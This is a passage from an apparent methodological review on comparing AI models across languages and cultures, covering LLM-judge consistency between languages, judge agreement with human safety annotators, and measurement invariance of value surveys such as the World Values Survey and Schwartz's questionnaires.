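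These figures make the judges seem more erratic than they were. On one reading-comprehension dataset, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7 per cent of the answers and had a kappa of only 0.14. At that acceptance rate, verdicts in two languages would match 95.4 per cent of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.14 means they matched 96 per cent of the time. The highest kappa in the study, GPT-4o's 0.54 on summaries, corresponds to verdicts matching only 79 per cent of the time. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, had the same problem and warn that kappa falls towards zero when nearly all the answers are good.

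Kappa also doesn't measure the direction of disagreements, which determines the judge gap. If a judge changes its verdict on 15 per cent of replies between two languages, but equally often each way, the averages stay the same. If it changes only 5 per cent of verdicts but is always harsher in Thai, it creates a gap of 5 percentage points.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on safety. GPT-4o-mini wrote replies to about 350 prompts, and the researchers machine-translated them from English into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Some prompts concerned violence or crime. The others asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. On the second kind, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave matching safety verdicts across languages 80 per cent of the time,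 with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.58. Command-A's verdicts matched 98.7 per cent of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was 0.09 because it gave nearly every reply the same label.

When grading its own replies, GPT-4o-mini gave all of them the same safety verdict in every language, so its scores were consistent across languages but carried no information. Results were better on violence and crime, where four of the six judges had a corrected agreement of at least 0.75. Judge gaps may therefore be smaller for overt harms than for bad advice.

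### Switching between English and Chinese

In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) had four judges compare 419 pairs of replies, where one reply in each pair was known to follow the instruction better. The judges compared each pair in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two, with the replies in both orders. With some additional comparisons, this gave 13,408 verdicts. Changing from English to Chinese or to the mixture altered between 10.7 and 14.4 per cent of a judge's verdicts.

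All four judges were most accurate in English. GPT-4.1 Mini picked the better reply 77.9 per cent of the time in English and 71.7 per cent in Chinese. Since 14.1 per cent of its verdicts changed between right and wrong across the two languages, about 10 per cent must have gone from right in English to wrong in Chinese, and 4 per cent the other way. Ordinary instability could explain changes in both directions, but not the net loss of 6 percentage points.

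Translation could explain some of that loss. GPT-4.1 Mini also translated the pairs, and if it improved the weaker reply in translation, a sound verdict would be counted as wrong. Yin's automatic checks flagged 19 suspicious items, and excluding them hardly changed the results, but no person reviewed the full set.

When Yin had the judges compare a good English reply with its Chinese translation, they called a tie 82 to 98 per cent of the time, and most of the remaining verdicts favoured the Chinese version. A judge can therefore be less accurate in a language without being biased against it. Lower accuracy shrinks the measured differences between models, much as a lower loading does. Suppose model X's replies are better than model Y's 80 per cent of the time. X would win 67 per cent of comparisons under a judge that is right 79 per cent of the time, and 64 per cent under one that is right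 73 per cent of the time.

Because these judges chose between two replies, a general tendency to judge Chinese replies harshly would cancel out. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the same judges would fail more Chinese replies on a pass-or-fail benchmark.

### Instructions and model versions

Evaluators also have to choose the language of the judge's instructions. Mehrabi and colleagues compared nine ways of prompting four open-weight judges in 27 languages, collecting more than a million scores from 1 to 5, mostly for reference answers written by people. Translating the instructions and rubric into the language of the answer made Gemma 3 score answers 0.83 points higher on average and Aya Expanse score them 0.32 points lower.

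Some individual languages had larger changes than the average. With Aya, translated instructions raised scores by 0.22 in Spanish and lowered them by 2.16 in Yoruba, so the gap between the two languages changed by 2.38 points even though the answers were the same. Native speakers had checked the translated instructions in only some of the languages, so poor translations may be partly responsible. Gemma's gain is less impressive than it looks, because its scores under the basic English prompt were unusually low and recovered under other prompts too.

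A judge's scores can also change when its developer releases a new version. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and compared five pairs of older and newer models. The average score shifted significantly in all five pairs, and the largest shift was a drop of 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. An evaluator who graded English replies before such an update and Swahili replies after it would find a language gap even if the tested model behaved identically in both languages. The study risked a similar problem when the provider withdrew one judge between the Portuguese and English rounds, but Sunkavalli left that judge out of the English results instead of replacing it.

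For the Portuguese essays, rewording the rubric barely changed the order of the judges from harshest to most lenient (a rank correlation of 0.89), but for the English essays it changed the order considerably (0.56). The essays and rubrics also differed between the two languages, so the contrast may not be due to language.

### Language models on a human severity scale

Sachdeva and Boudol used the many-facet Rasch model to compare language models with the people who rated the hate-speech corpus. They first estimated, from the human ratings alone, how hateful each comment is and how difficult each of the ten questions is. They then had nine language models answer the same questions about 70 comments, each rated by more than 200 people. They kept the comment and question values fixed and estimated only each model's severity and the thresholds between answer categories, so the models' severities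 were on the same scale as people's.

All nine models were more severe than the median human rater, meaning they chose the more hateful answers more readily. GPT-5.4 was the closest to people and Llama 3.3 the furthest away. They differed by 1.09 logits, so Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about three times GPT-5.4's. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be less severe (r = 0.52).

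A single severity does not fully describe a model, because there is also differential item functioning between people and models. The models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their overall severity predicted, but less readily rated comments as dehumanizing or as calling for violence or genocide. For example, one comment swears at an immigrant and tells them to learn the language. About 65 per cent of people rated it as dehumanizing, compared with two of the nine models. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models interpret the questions about extreme content more literally than people do.

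Sachdeva and Boudol had the nine models rate 5,990 comments to test whether severity depends on whom a comment targets. They added a term d for each combination of language model and targeted group. A negative d means that the language model rates comments about that group as more hateful than its general severity predicts. Of the 126 d terms (nine models and 14 groups), 82 differed significantly from zero. All nine models were harsher on comments about Muslims, and most were more lenient on comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, the more capable models tended to be more lenient and the less capable ones harsher.

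A platform might use one of these models to compare two countries, where hateful comments mostly target Muslims in the first and gay people in the second. The model would overstate the problem in the first country relative to the second, and correcting for its average severity would not remove the error. But d only measures how far the model departs from the human ratings, and human raters' severity also varies with the target. If the original raters overlooked hostility towards Muslims, a model that flags more of it could be more accurate.

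Using several judges would not necessarily expose such a bias. The language models agreed with one another more than people did on nine of the ten questions, but all nine models were more severe than the median person. Agreement was high (0.76) even on the question about violence, where the estimated thresholds were out of order, so a higher answer did not always require a more hateful comment. The thresholds may have been out of order partly because the models rarely used some of the middle answers.

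The corpus is mostly in English, so these results concern differences between the groups that comments target, not between languages. Researchers could use the same method to compare languages by grouping translated comments by language instead of by target.

### Checking judges against people

Researchers who use LLM judges in many languages often have little evidence that the judges work in each language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, found that in many of them researchers relied on a single judge and trusted its verdicts too readily.

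The joint exercise by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science compared its judge's verdicts with human labels in ten languages. The two differed on 18.9 per cent of replies in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin, but on no more than 5 per cent in four other languages. In the worst case, where every disagreement is an unacceptable reply that the judge accepted, the judge would inflate the Japanese acceptance rate by about 14 percentage points more than the rate in any of those four languages. That is about as large as the differences the human annotators found between languages. The distortion would be smaller if the judge also rejected some acceptable replies, because the errors would partly cancel.

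The most common cause of disagreement was a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. In one example, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked whether they could use it for a DNA test. The reply explained what the test requires and advised consulting a professional. The judge accepted it because it was factual and included a warning, while the annotator felt that its tone and detail encouraged the user. Such errors depend on how the tested model writes, so they can also distort comparisons between two models in the same language. A model that usually warns before helping will appear safer than one that helps without a warning.

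The disagreement rates are hard to compare between languages. Attempts to override a model's instructions caused the most disagreement outside English, but the Cantonese test included none. Each language also had its own small team of annotators, and a strict team raises the disagreement rate just as a lenient judge does.

Judges may do worse still when a fault depends on local knowledge. For *JuICE* (2026), native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked cultural and linguistic errors in stories and advice written by language models. One story set in Indonesia used jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesian readers associate it with funerals. None of the judges tested found more than 48 per cent of the marked errors. Most of these errors were not safety problems, but a judge that misses them could also miss a local insult or threat.

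Zhang and colleagues had much better results with GPT-5.2, the judge in their study of safety in ten languages. Two human evaluators labelled 300 replies and agreed with the judge on 93.2 to 96.6 per cent of them, with a kappa of 0.80 to 0.83. Judges from three developers also agreed well with one another on 9,450 replies (0.75).

High overall agreement can still hide a judge gap. In the Swahili example, the judge correctly labels 99 per cent of English answers and 94 per cent of Swahili ones. With equal numbers of each, overall agreement is 96.5 per cent and kappa is 0.89, yet the judge ranks the two languages in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues' check covered only 30 replies per language. Even if five of those were unsafe, a judge that misses a quarter of unsafe answers would catch all five about 24 per cent of the time. The evaluators read six of the languages through Google Translate,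 so they could have missed the same details as the judge. Kappa was 0.96 for English alone, which suggests that agreement was lower in the other languages.

The judge is nevertheless unlikely to explain their main result, that Grok models were least safe in English. If the models were equally unsafe in English and Bengali, the judge would have to miss 44 per cent of unsafe Bengali answers and no unsafe English ones to produce the reported rates of 22.0 per cent in English and 12.3 per cent in Bengali. The same judge also rated many GPT models less safe in Swahili or Javanese than in English, so it was not simply lenient outside English. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some bias between languages probably remains, and the judge could easily account for a gap of a few percentage points.

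## Value surveys as a standard for models

Studies of a model's cultural alignment use people's survey answers as the standard. Evaluators usually give the model questions from the World Values Survey or the European Social Survey and calculate how far its answers are from those of each country. If the model's answers are closer to Sweden's than to Bulgaria's, evaluators conclude that it is better aligned with Swedish values. That conclusion assumes that the questions measure the same values in Sweden as in Bulgaria, and the same values in models as in people.

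### The World Values Survey

In 2016 the political scientists Alemán and Woods used data from 1981 to 2014 to test the survey's main value scales: the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map (traditional to secular values, and survival to self-expression values) and the newer index of emancipative values. According to Sokolov's *The Index of Emancipative Values* (2018), they concluded that the scales are mostly not comparable between countries, except among a few Western post-industrial societies. Sokolov agrees with the conclusion but finds the test of the emancipative index incomplete, because Alemán and Woods used 11 of its 12 items and compared only four of the survey's ten cultural zones, three of them each represented by a single country.

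Sokolov therefore tested the full index in all ten zones. The index has four parts with three items each. "Autonomy" concerns whether children should learn independence and imagination rather than obedience; "choice" concerns the acceptability of divorce, abortion and homosexuality; "equality" concerns women's education, jobs and political leadership; and "voice" concerns free speech and people's say in decisions.

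Welzel, who created the index, had reported loadings that were almost all above 0.7, but he had pooled people from 95 countries in one analysis. Pooling can produce high loadings even if the items are unrelated within each country. Suppose most people in country A accept divorce and value imagination in children, and most people in country B do neither. The two items will correlate in the pooled data even if, within each country, people who accept divorce are no more likely than others to value imagination.

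When Sokolov analysed each zone separately, every zone had at least one item with a loading that was below 0.3, negative or indistinguishable from zero. In some zones, the software could find a solution only after he left items out. The index therefore fails even configural invariance, and its scores may reflect different things in different places. This affects *GYROval*, which uses the index to assess models.

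Only "choice" proved suitable for comparing countries. Its three items had high loadings in every zone, and it was comparable across all the countries in the survey under a more lenient test, described below. But it covers only attitudes to sex, marriage and reproduction, so a model could match a country closely on abortion and differ from it completely on free speech.

Saakyan and colleagues sorted safety raters into four quadrants based on the same disputed axes, so an error in a country's level could put its raters in the wrong group. Welzel and Inglehart reject invariance tests for their indices, as part of a wider dispute over whether comparison requires invariance.

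### Schwartz's value questionnaires

The European Social Survey uses the 21-portrait version of psychologist Shalom Schwartz's values questionnaire, which Cieciuch and Davidov tested and which has a better record on invariance. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) summarizes earlier studies of these portraits. Researchers could distinguish only seven values instead of the intended ten, and had to merge some neighbouring ones. The seven reached metric invariance across countries but not scalar invariance.

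The largest test used a newer questionnaire with 57 portraits, three for each of 19 values. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, collected answers from 53,472 people in 32 language versions. They tested the values in four broad families, with these results for CFI:

| Family of values | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
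| Self-transcendence (such as care for others and for nature) | .953 | .947 | .877 |
| Openness to change (such as independence and excitement) | .941 | .930 | .823 |
| Conservation (such as security and tradition) | .940 | .933 | .865 |
| Self-enhancement (achievement and power) | .941 | .923 | .803 |

Schwartz and Cieciuch conclude that the first three families have metric invariance, although the drop in CFI for openness to change (.011) is slightly over their limit of .01. For self-enhancement, the configural model already had a poor RMSEA, and after they modified the model to improve this, CFI still fell by .021 at the metric step. The self-enhancement model also tended to fit worse in less developed countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that people who face scarcity may distinguish less between success, wealth and power.

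No family came close to scalar invariance. CFI fell by .068 to .120 at that step, about seven to twelve times the limit.

Exact scalar invariance rarely holds across dozens of groups, partly because it requires so many equality constraints, and one awkward translation in one country is enough to violate one. For 19 values with three items each, the scalar step adds 38 constraints with two groups and 1,824 with 49. Suppose each constraint has an independent 98 per cent chance of holding. For a single value, all of them would hold 96 per cent of the time with two groups, but only 14 per cent with 49.

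The number of groups cannot fully explain these drops in CFI. CFI compares the added misfit with that of a baseline model, whose misfit also grows with each new group, so many trivial differences would hardly change it. Drops this large suggest that people with the same values often gave noticeably different answers to the same portrait. Culture may not be the only cause, because most of the samples were convenience samples, and their average ages ranged from 19 in Costa Rica to about 46 in South Africa.

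Schwartz and Cieciuch warn that comparisons of average values across the groups could be biased, but they allow comparisons of value hierarchies, the order in which people in each group rank the 19 values. That seems too generous, because the order comes from average answers, which include the intercepts. A translation that makes the tradition portraits sound old-fashioned could therefore move tradition down a country's ranking without any change in what people value.

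### Allowing small differences

An exact test treats any difference between intercepts as a violation, even one too small to affect a comparison. Bayesian approximate invariance, which Bengt Muthén and Tihomir Asparouhov proposed in 2013, allows small differences.

The analyst first states how far the loadings and intercepts may differ between groups by giving each difference a prior distribution with a mean of zero and a small variance. A variance of 0.01 means a standard deviation of 0.1, so the analyst expects 95 per cent of the differences to be smaller than about 0.2. For intercepts on a six-point scale, that is a difference of a fifth of a point between two countries.

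The software then combines the prior with the data. This pulls each estimated difference towards zero, so a difference becomes large only if the data strongly support it. The software lists the parameters that differ by more than the prior allows, and the analyst can release them and run the model again.

The analyst judges the fit by comparing the real data with data simulated from the model. This comparison gives a posterior predictive p-value, which is around 0.5 for a model that fits well and close to zero for one that fits badly. If the fit is still poor, the analyst can drop the groups that cause the misfit.

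*The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* (Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) applied both tests to three portraits from the European Social Survey that measure universalism: treating everyone equally, listening to people who are different, and caring for nature. The data came from 173,071 people in 15 countries and six survey rounds between 2002 and 2012, which made 90 groups, one for each country in each round.

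The exact test allowed mean comparisons across only 37 groups, even after one of the three intercepts was allowed to vary. It excluded Switzerland and Denmark in every round because two of the three portraits worked differently there. The approximate test kept 73 groups, using a prior variance of 0.05, under which intercepts can easily differ by 0.4 points on the six-point scale. Even so, the final model's p-value was 0.052, far below the 0.5 that indicates a good fit.

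The choice of method also changed the findings. The simple averages suggest that universalism rose in Poland between 2002 and 2012 and stayed the same in Ireland. The approximate model shows no change in Poland and a slight rise in Ireland. Zercher and colleagues conclude that the simple averages are biased, because only the approximate model fits the data acceptably. They may be right, but the true means are unknown, and the prior and the released parameters could have affected the approximate model's estimates.

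Cieciuch and colleagues compared exact and approximate tests of invariance on the 19 values, with 3,011 people in eight countries, six of them in Europe. An earlier exact test had found scalar invariance for ten values, in several cases for only some of the countries. Approximate invariance held for 16 values with a prior variance of 0.01, and for all 19 with a prior variance of 0.02.

One of those three was stimulation, the desire for excitement and novelty, which had passed the exact test in all eight countries. A more lenient test should not reject a scale that a stricter one accepts. The two tests probably measure fit differently, since the exact test relied on changes in indices such as CFI. Some of the disagreement between exact and approximate results may therefore come from how fit was measured rather than from the differences the approximate test permits.

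Cieciuch and colleagues leave open how large the variance may be before comparisons become misleading. This depends on the size of the gap an evaluator wants to interpret. If all three intercepts are 0.2 points lower in one country than in another, its average is also 0.2 points lower, even if people in both countries hold the same values.

### Minimising the total difference

In 2014, Asparouhov and Muthén introduced another way to compare many groups, the invariance-alignment method, which is unrelated to AI alignment. The analyst first fits the configural model with every group's latent mean set to 0 and its variance to 1, so all the differences between groups appear in the loadings and intercepts. The software then searches for the latent means and variances that minimize the total of these differences. Any change in a group's latent mean comes with a matching change in its intercepts,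 so the model fits the data exactly as well as before.

The method adds up roughly the square roots of the differences, so one large difference adds less to the total than several moderate ones. In the earlier example of the AI assistant, group A averaged 4 on all four items and group B averaged 4, 4, 4 and 3. If B's latent mean is 0, the intercepts differ by 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the total is 1. If B's latent mean is −1, they differ by 1, 0.8, 0.9 and 0, and the total is about 2.8. Because the first total is smaller, the method sets B's latent mean to 0 and attributes the gap to the item "trustworthy".

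Like the choice of anchor items, this answer depends on most items being sound, which the fit cannot confirm. The method also needs a configural model that fits, so it cannot fix the emancipative index, which lacks one.

Sandoval-Hernández, Carrasco and Eryilmaz (2025), in *A critical evaluation of alignment optimization for improving cross-national comparability*, note that researchers disagree about how many faulty parameters are too many. Asparouhov and Muthén suggested a limit of 25 per cent, while others use 20 per cent, so two analysts can reach opposite conclusions from the same results. Researchers studying student questionnaires have not found that alignment optimization substantially improves comparability.

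Sandoval-Hernández and colleagues applied the invariance-alignment method to an international survey of about 260,000 teachers and 13,000 school principals in 48 education systems. Only one teacher scale and one principal scale had reached scalar invariance under the exact test. With the alignment method, all the principal scales met the criteria, but many of the teacher scales did not. Sample size may be part of the reason, since a difference between two intercepts is much harder to detect with an average of about 270 principals per system than with more than 5,000 teachers.

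### Whether a model is a comparable respondent

Even a survey that worked perfectly across countries might not work for a language model. To test metric invariance, an analyst examines how answers to different questions vary together across respondents. A model that gives the same answers every time provides no variation to analyse. Sühr and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed whether a model should count as one respondent or as a population.

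As an example, they treated GPT-4 as a population and had it complete a 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times. One item, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, is supposed to measure open-mindedness. Its loading was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in GPT-4's answers, so open-mindedness accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in people's answers to the item but only about 6 per cent of the variation between GPT-4's runs. They had to leave out another 18 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time.

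The example is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a test of it. People's answers vary because their personalities differ, whereas answers from 100 runs of one model vary because the software picks words partly at random. These two kinds of variation are unlikely to have the same structure.

Sühr and colleagues also explain why average scores similar to those of humans are poor evidence that a questionnaire works for models. Human averages on personality tests are often near the middle of the scale. Many items are worded in reverse, so a model that chooses the same option for every item will also average near the middle.

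Digital twins may be more comparable to human respondents. To create one, researchers give a language model a real person's earlier survey answers and other details, then ask it to answer new questions as that person would. Each twin is based on a particular person, so twins vary for the same kinds of reasons that people do. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built twins with four models and compared their answers to a personality questionnaire with those of their human counterparts. They used network analysis, which groups items by how strongly their answers are related and calculates loadings similar to those in a factor model.

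Many of the twins reproduced the expected five groups of items, one for each major personality trait. Those based on Gemma-4-31B-it did so regardless of how much information the researchers provided. But no comparison between people and twins reached metric invariance, and more than half of the items had significantly different loadings. The loadings were often stronger for the twins, which suggests that a twin's answers are more consistent with one another than a real person's. Adjusting the twins' answers to match the human distribution did not help, and it weakened the correlation between each twin's answers and its human counterpart's.

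The study concerns personality rather than values, but its twins had detailed profiles, while the models in most studies of cultural alignment answer without any information about a person. If the twins fail the metric test even with this advantage, we have little reason to assume that a model without a profile would pass.

A model's answers can also change with the format of the survey. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the answer options and varied whether the model had to reply with a number or with the text of the option. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the answers of 15 countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

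A model could therefore appear closest to one country when the options run from "very important" to "not at all important" and closest to another when they run the other way. People's answers also depend on the order of options, though the experiment did not measure by how much. The effect largely cancels out when human surveys in two countries use the same format, but not when a researcher compares people with a model that reacts to the format differently. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

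### Ten models and the European Social Survey

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, used more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They put 47 questions from the survey's 2023–24 round to ten models and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The questions covered trust, politics, climate change and attitudes to gay people, as well as Schwartz's 21 portraits. Each model answered every question 20 times in English, and its most common answer counted. For each person and question, the alignment score is

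score = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

The researchers then averaged the scores over questions and people. The models' answers were closer to those of people with more education, higher incomes and greater interest in politics. Among countries, Sweden had the highest average score and Bulgaria the lowest, with a gap of 0.09. The gaps between countries hardly changed when Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's respondents to match the whole sample on age, education, religion and other characteristics, so differences in the make-up of the populations did not explain them.

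The score rewards answers in the middle of the scale. If opinions are spread evenly over a five-point question, a model that always answers 3 scores 0.76 on average, and one that always answers 5 scores 0.60. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tended to choose the midpoint, and they had the two highest overall scores, 0.75 and 0.71. A high score can therefore mean that a model avoids taking a position. Wightman and colleagues checked whether groups differed only because some people give more extreme answers. They found this did not explain the main patterns but could contribute to them, especially for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large.

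Wightman and colleagues write that research on the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey suggests the concepts are stable enough across the countries they studied. But the research they cite doesn't support comparing levels. As they report earlier, Alemán and Woods found that the World Values Survey scales lack configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. The studies of the European Social Survey found metric invariance, and only for the portraits, which make up fewer than half of the 47 questions.

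Much of the difference between countries also seems to come from the questions without such evidence. On the full set of questions, a person's country explained 7 to 28 per cent of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model. On the portraits alone, it explained much less for six of the ten models. People in different countries may disagree more about climate policy or gay rights than about abstract values, but nobody has shown that questions on those topics work the same way in every country.

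The gap of 0.09 between Sweden's and Bulgaria's scores corresponds to 0.54 points on a six-point question. To produce the whole gap, faulty translation or response habits would have to shift Bulgarian answers by at least half a point on average, nearly always away from the model's answer. That is possible for a few questions but unlikely for all of them, so some of the gap is probably real. But when two countries' scores differ by only 0.01, a shift of 0.06 points is enough to reverse their order, and even the strictest approximate test described above would allow a shift of that size.

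### What a score can support without scalar invariance

Metric invariance lets an evaluator compare slopes and ask, for instance, whether support for universalism rises with education as steeply in Poland as in Spain. The evaluator could then have a model answer as people with different levels of education and check whether it reproduces the slope. This would also require equal loadings in people and models, which Zhang and Ma did not find.

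An alignment score measures the distance between the level of a model's answers and the level of a population's answers, so it depends on the intercepts. Suppose people in one country would answer 5 to a well-translated question, but a poor translation lowers their answers to 4. A model that answers 4 will look perfectly aligned, and one that answers 5 will look worse, although 5 is closer to what people there think.

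Safety benchmarks can still compare models when the prompts are harder for every model, because the added difficulty cancels out. A shift in people's survey answers does not cancel out, since it moves them towards one model and away from another. Without scalar invariance, an evaluator therefore cannot safely rank countries by their closeness to a model, or models by their closeness to a country, unless the gaps are larger than any plausible shift.

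Patterns that recur in many countries are more trustworthy. Wightman and colleagues predicted people's alignment scores from their country and social characteristics, and letting the effect of education or income vary between countries improved the predictions only moderately. The models' tendency to be closer to educated and wealthy people therefore seems to be similar across Europe. Bad translation is unlikely to explain this, since the same pattern would have to arise from different translations in 30 countries. But educated people might use the answer scales differently from others in every country, and ruling that out would require testing invariance between education levels.

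## Whether comparison requires invariance

Christian Welzel maintains that his index of emancipative values is usable even though it fails invariance tests. In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue that methodologists misread what the tests detect. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) defend the tests in the same journal issue, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*. Their co-author Bengt Muthén helped to invent both the approximate test and the invariance-alignment method. If Welzel's side is right, evaluators could compare safety scores between countries and languages even when the scores fail the tests.

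### Scales that run out of room

If most people in a country choose the highest answer on a closed scale, their answers vary little, and two items may correlate less there than in a country where answers are spread out. A factor model can then give the items different loadings in the two countries. Welzel and colleagues call this a main source of non-invariance. The effect is arithmetic and can occur in any culture, so in their view a failed test does not show that people understood the items differently.

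Safety benchmarks are prone to this problem, because many models answer nearly every prompt safely. Suppose 100 models answer an easier and a harder prompt, first in English and then in Swahili:

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Safe on both prompts | 90 | 50 |
| Unsafe on the harder prompt only | 9 | 10 |
| Unsafe on both prompts | 1 | 40 |
| Correlation between the prompts | 0.30 | 0.82 |

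The two prompts could work identically in both languages. Every model that fails the easier one also fails the harder one, and the models are simply less robust in Swahili. Yet neither correlation could be any higher, because the pass rates of the two prompts set a cap:

highest correlation = √(odds of failing the easier prompt / odds of failing the harder prompt)

In English these odds are 1 to 99 and 10 to 90. Ten models fail one prompt and only one fails the other, so at least nine must pass one prompt and fail the other. An analyst who treats the answers as continuous could mistake the weaker English correlation for a weaker loading.

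Meuleman and colleagues reply that factor models for ordered categories already deal with this. Such a model, like item response theory, can explain both columns of the table with the same two prompts and a set of models that is less robust in Swahili. In their rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) offer a mathematical proof that unequal group means produce non-invariance on closed scales. They aim it at multiple-group factor analysis, "especially in its mainstream version", so it may have less force against models for ordered categories.

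The better model still needs enough unsafe answers in the data. If the one model that failed the easier English prompt had passed the harder one, and the failure rates had stayed the same, the correlation would have been −0.03 instead of 0.30. With so few failures, no method can establish much about how a prompt works. When nearly every answer on a benchmark is safe, passing or failing an invariance test is therefore only weak evidence about whether the instrument is sound.

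The arithmetic cannot explain every failure, though. Sokolov found some negative loadings in the emancipative index, and a cap can weaken a positive correlation but cannot make it negative.

### A shared tendency or a list of harms

Factor tests assume a reflective measure, in which the construct causes the responses. If one attitude to immigration shapes all of a person's answers about it, those answers should correlate. A formative measure defines the construct as a combination of the responses. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, gives the example of alcohol consumption. A survey can add up someone's drinks whether or not people who drink a lot of beer also drink a lot of wine.

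Welzel and his colleagues regard value indices as formative. On this view, a country with strong support for gender equality and weak support for free speech can be as emancipated overall as a country with the opposite pattern. The items need not correlate, so a factor test checks a condition the index does not have to meet.

Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel's side gives too little theoretical reason for this reading and ignores its drawbacks for validation. One drawback is that correlations can no longer show that an item doesn't belong. If a researcher added a question about shoe size to the index, its lack of correlation with the other items would not count against it. A formative score also cannot explain the answers, because, as Borsboom (2006) points out in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, a sum of answers cannot be what caused them. An evaluator who defines safety as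 a total of safe responses therefore cannot explain a model's refusal by saying that the model is safe.

Many safety scores look formative. A regulator may want to know how much harmful help a model gives with fraud, weapons and privacy violations, whether or not models that help with one also help with the others. If the score is a list of separate harms, low correlations between them and unequal loadings are not faults.

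The formative reading removes the need for items to correlate, but each item still has to count the same thing in every group. A drinking survey goes wrong if a "glass" of wine holds 125 ml in one country and 250 ml in another. A count of harms goes wrong in the same way if a translation changes what a prompt asks, as with MultiJail's car question.

It also makes the weights matter more. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10 per cent of fraud prompts and 2 per cent of weapons prompts in English, compared with 4 and 6 per cent in Thai. With equal weights, English has the worse score, 6 per cent against 5. If weapons count three times as much as fraud, Thai is worse, at 5.5 per cent against 4. The right weights depend on how bad each harm is, which can't be determined from the model's answers.

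The strong first factor in MultiJail fits the reflective reading, in which a general readiness to refuse drives the answers. But it does not prove it, because the entries in a list can correlate too. People who drink more beer may well drink more wine, but their total drinking is still the sum of the two. Weak correlations are more informative. The copyright prompts in HarmBench were only loosely related to the others, so one latent variable does not account well for the whole benchmark, although a list of harms could still include them.

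An experiment would be better evidence than correlations. If a developer trained a model to refuse only fraud requests and it also began to refuse weapons requests, a shared tendency would be a plausible explanation. If only the fraud answers changed, the list would be the better description. The right reading also depends on what the evaluator claims. An evaluator who says "this model is more inclined to refuse" is describing a tendency and needs to test whether one exists, but one who says "this model gives less harmful help" may mean only a total.

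### Links with outside variables

Welzel and Inglehart (2015) propose a different test of validity in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*. They argue that a construct's items may not correlate at all among individuals even when its country averages are strongly linked to other variables, and they treat those links as the main evidence that an index measures something real. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel (2016) complains that scholars who insist on internal coherence throw out constructs that have such links. He was answering *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, in which Rudnev (2016) described testing a related index and finding so much non-invariance that his models would not converge.

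Meuleman and colleagues reply that linking scores to an outside variable is a comparison between countries, so it requires the scores to be comparable. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20 per cent of prompts in each of four countries. An automated judge detects all of them in the richest country's language but misses 10, 20 and 30 per cent in the languages of the three poorer ones. From richest to poorest, the reported rates are then 20, 18, 16 and 14 per cent, so they rise with national income even though the model behaves identically in all four countries.

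The same judge could also hide a real link between national wealth and the rate. If the true rates were 20, 22, 25 and 29 per cent, from the richest country to the poorest, the judge would report about 20 per cent in all four.

Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, take a milder position than Meuleman's group. They agree that a narrow use of factor tests can mislead, especially when the data violate the tests' assumptions, but don't think finding the expected links with other variables rules out bias. In the rejoinder, Welzel and colleagues maintain that the emancipative index keeps its explanatory and predictive power despite non-invariance. Links with many different variables would be hard to attribute to chance, but a single bias that follows economic development could produce links with wealth, education and democracy, because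 the three tend to go together across countries.

The dispute resumed with *The Mismeasure of Culture* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), which traces invariance requirements to concerns about fairness in high-stakes decisions about individuals and argues that they rarely suit comparative research. That history is more accurate for educational testing than for factor analysis. Kusano and colleagues would accept a non-invariant cultural construct if it has external validity at the group level.

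A commentary, *The mismeasure of comparability*, tested this proposal in a simulation based on their data. Unequal intercepts or thresholds generally weakened the correlations between countries' scores and outside variables and made them less stable. Bias in the same direction as the construct inflated the correlations, and bias in the opposite direction suppressed them. Adjusting the total scores for demographic differences did not solve the problem, because the bias was in the items. The commentary still agrees with Kusano and colleagues that invariance should not be a precondition for comparison.

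### Comparing without invariance

The methodologists Robitzsch and Lüdtke, whose critique Bratt discusses, argue that a valid comparison does not require invariance. When invariance fails, the gap between two groups varies from item to item, but it can still be averaged. Medical researchers similarly report a drug's average effect even though it helps some patients more than others.

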